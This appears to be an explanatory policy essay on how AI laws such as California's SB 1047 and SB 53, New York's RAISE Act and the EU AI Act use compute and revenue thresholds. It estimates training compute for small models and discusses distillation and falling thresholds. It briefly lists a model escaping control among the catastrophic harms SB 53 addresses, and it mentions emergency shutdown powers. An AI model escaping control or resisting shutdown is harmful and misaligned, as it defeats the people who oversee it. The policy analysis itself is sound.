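SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one draft also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 450 times the estimated training compute for Llama 3.2 1B. A later text, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, adds a $10 million cost threshold for these fine-tuned models.

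Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of these thresholds. In his veto message, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The two decisions can be reconciled because SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed broader safety obligations.

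An early version of California's SB 53 defined a large developer by compute alone, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California State Assembly committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". According to a later Assembly analysis, the bill's authors raised it to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold "to address opposition concerns". They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The analysis gives political reasons for these changes and does not cite evidence that models below 10²⁶ operations are harmless.

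*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the final act, requires any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about the model when releasing it and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If the developer's revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize its risk assessments. A startup earning $400 million could therefore publish the weights of a very powerful model without writing such a framework.

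The act also limits developers' ability to justify open releases by arguing that dangerous information is already public. When assessing catastrophic risk, a developer may disregard information only if the public can already get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". It can't disregard dangerous information merely because another company's open model already provides it.

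### New York and the changes of 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same thresholds as SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53, including a revenue threshold of $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with the EU's code of practice and finds that they have similar methods but differ in whom they cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois as a state with a frontier AI law.

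California may soon go further. In November 2026, Governor Newsom backed recommendations for baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to work on them with the legislature from January. It is unclear from the announcement whether "all" includes a company that publishes only a 1-billion-parameter model. If it does, California would drop the size exemption for at least some duties.

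SB 53 also requires an annual review of its definitions. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, but only the legislature can make changes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### Where actual models fall

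The standard estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per training token, shows how far small models are from the main thresholds. The table counts every parameter in these models, because all of them are active for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
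| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Only the 405-billion-parameter Llama passes the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and none of these models passes 10²⁶. To find how much text a model would need to reach a threshold C, one can rearrange the formula:

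tokens = C / (6 × parameters)

A 27-billion-parameter model would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 62 trillion tokens, more than four times what Google used for Gemma 3 27B. It would need about 617 trillion to reach 10²⁶. Llama 3.2 1B would need about 1,355 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, about 150 times what Meta used. A mixture-of-experts model uses less training compute for its size because it activates only some of its parameters for each token. Gemma 4 26B activates 3.8 billion, so it would need about 440 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵.

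By contrast, some small models exceed the 10²³ guideline and others fall below it. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens needs only about 460 million parameters to exceed it. The estimated training compute of Llama 3.2 1B is below the guideline, while that of the 3B model is above it.

The 1B result is less certain than it looks. Meta reports that training the model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so at full speed they would have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, twenty times the formula's estimate. That estimate therefore implies that the processors averaged about 5% of their peak, which would be very low, even though processors never run at their peak throughout training. Meta may have used its hardware inefficiently, or the hours may include work that the formula leaves out. If the processors averaged more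 than about 7.5% of their peak, the model exceeded 10²³ operations, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether they did.

### Does the teacher count?

Adding the compute for Llama 3.2 1B's 8-billion-parameter parent and 70-billion-parameter teacher brings its total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 100 times the 1B model's own figure. Even this total, from the broadest method of counting, is below the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵. The counting method would affect whether a small model crossed a threshold if it were distilled from a flagship that had itself passed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

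The laws treat such a model differently:

- The American order didn't mention distillation. Its definition excluded a small student model by parameter count anyway, whatever the size of its teacher.
- The EU AI Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic training data, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. This should include the computing used to run a teacher while it writes text for a student, but the preamble does not mention the computing that went into training the teacher.
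- SB 1047 counted models fine-tuned from covered ones. Its definition of a covered model did not mention distillation.
- SB 53 counts the original training run and any "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. This wording arguably covers pruning, so the 8-billion-parameter parent of Llama 3.2 1B would count. The act is silent about distillation, and nothing in its definition clearly brings in the 70-billion-parameter teacher.
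- The RAISE Act, as first passed, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

New York's clause was the most direct attempt to deal with the problem, but its cost threshold would probably have missed a model like Llama 3.2 1B even if its teacher had been a frontier model. Llama 3.2 1B took 370,000 processor-hours to train, so each hour would have had to cost more than $13, several times the usual rental price, to reach $5 million. Adding all 86,000 hours Meta used to generate the teachers' scores for both small models would not change the result. The later amendments rewrote the act's definitions, so the clause is better evidence of how a legislature can address distillation than of what New York will enforce.

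Training compute is even harder to count when a model combines the work of different companies, as DeepSeek's version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B did. SB 53 applies only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company that downloads someone else's powerful model and fine-tunes it with little compute isn't a frontier developer under the law, even if the result is more dangerous than the original.

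### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

Before training a model, a developer can estimate the compute it will use from the planned number of parameters and tokens. The model's dangerous abilities become clear only later, if at all. Under a rule based on test results alone, a company would learn its obligations only after it had paid for training.

SB 53 makes these practical advantages explicit. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department's review of the definitions must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is harder to verify, as the uncertainty about Llama 3.2 1B shows. Revenue is easier to verify for a public company, but it measures the company's means to address a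 risk rather than any property of the model.

Thresholds also spare small companies and university groups from duties meant for companies with large legal and safety teams. These exemptions are justified only if the exempt models rarely cause the harm a law is trying to prevent. SB 53 concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model escaping control. Model size is a more reasonable guide to the risk of harms this severe than to the risk of fraud or harassment.

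A threshold used as a first filter only needs to identify the models that deserve closer inspection. It can include some harmless models and still be useful, since an inspection can clear them. Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem, because nobody is required to inspect them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models individually. SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions but provides no equivalent power over a single model.

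Compute, the measure lawmakers have chosen, is also better than parameter count if they want a single number they can check early. It reflects the amount of training text, which explains much of the improvement in small models.

### When frontier models fall below the threshold

The case for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations became much weaker on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. He gave the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), while discussing how developers might agree on limits to AI progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the figure.

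In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quoted Anthropic's further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and noted that the total includes the later stages of training. The post raises the concern that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous models trained on smaller clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

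If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under SB 53 because of those models. But the act requires risk frameworks and transparency reports only for models above 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic would not have to produce either for a Claude model below that figure, even if the model was among the most capable in the world. The disclosure shows that a model below the threshold can still be at the frontier, which California's law was meant to track. It does not show that small models are dangerous, because it covers compute and not parameter counts.

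Better training methods have this effect on any fixed threshold. If they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of k each year, then after t years the requirement is

C(t) = C(0) / kᵗ

Suppose k is 3, so the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations when a law passed would take 10²⁵ about two years later and 10²⁴ after about four. To keep covering that ability, a legislature would have to lower its threshold at the same rate, which would bring in more of the small developers the threshold was supposed to exclude. A law that tracks only the frontier can instead leave an older but still dangerous ability unregulated once the frontier has advanced.

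Cost thresholds also weaken as computing becomes cheaper. SB 1047 covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. If the price of computing halved, a model that had barely exceeded both thresholds would cost only about $50 million to train and would no longer be covered, even though its capabilities were the same.

These laws do not count the computing done when a model is used. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations for a 200-token answer and 5.4 × 10¹⁴ for one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer answer may be much better, but neither adds to the training total.

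Kaplan's article discusses a possible alternative that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text. Pretraining loss measures a result of training rather than the computing used, so it would reflect improvements from more efficient methods. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A small model that became much better at science through reasoning training could therefore still have an unremarkable pretraining loss. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

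### The cliff for open developers

Open developers object to thresholds for a different reason. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) argues that exempting cheap or low-compute models creates a "regulatory cliff", where a developer that crosses the threshold suddenly faces uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy for the company behind Stable Diffusion, says that open models have already crossed the threshold in the EU.

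The European rules add duties abruptly at a compute threshold. An open-source developer that trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 61 trillion tokens would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If it used 62 trillion tokens, it would lose its open-source exemptions and take on the duties for systemic risk, though the two models would be almost identical. In principle, the developer could contest the classification, but it would have to make its case to the Commission.

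Brooks also argues that the burden falls more heavily on open developers than on closed ones, because open developers lose control of a model once they publish it. They may be unable to follow a rule that assumes such control. California's proposed requirement that companies be able to shut down their models would have this problem if it applied to published weights.

The complaint is weaker against SB 53. The act treats publishing weights as one way of deploying a model, alongside hosting it, and mostly requires reports that the developer can prepare in advance. The revenue threshold also makes the change in requirements less abrupt for companies that earn little. Brooks accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release and share the findings. He objects mainly to restrictions based on weak evidence.

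The sharp threshold at 10²⁵ also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, for example by distilling a large model into a smaller one or by using more compute when the model runs. But the small models in the table are so far below the threshold that it probably has little effect on how their developers train them.

### What an exemption means

In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature explained that it exempted smaller models because it wanted to watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The legislature therefore rejected the inference that an exempt model will always be safe. The act also encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents involving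 exempt models.

A developer can truthfully say that its 3-billion-parameter model falls outside SB 53, but this describes the model's training compute. Citing it as evidence of safety assumes that the legislature assessed whether models below the threshold are safe, which it did not. The EU can also designate models below its own threshold, and it would have no reason to do so if all of them were safe.

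Exempt models are still subject to other law. Fraud, extortion and the production of child sexual abuse material are crimes whatever software a person uses. The EU AI Act bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring, and sets further duties for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A company that screens applicants has those duties even if its model is open or has only 1 billion parameters. The Governor of California lists state laws on deepfakes, fraud, privacy, cybersecurity and companion chatbots. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models.

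Most of these rules govern what people do with a model after its release, so they give the developer little reason to test it beforehand. They are also hard to enforce against someone who uses a model privately at home. A California law does place a duty on developers at release. According to a legislative digest published by CalMatters, they must post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system they make publicly available in the state, if it was released in 2022 or later. The digest mentions no minimum size, so the developer of a model small enough to run on a phone may have to disclose what it was trained on, but not whether it could help someone carry out an attack.
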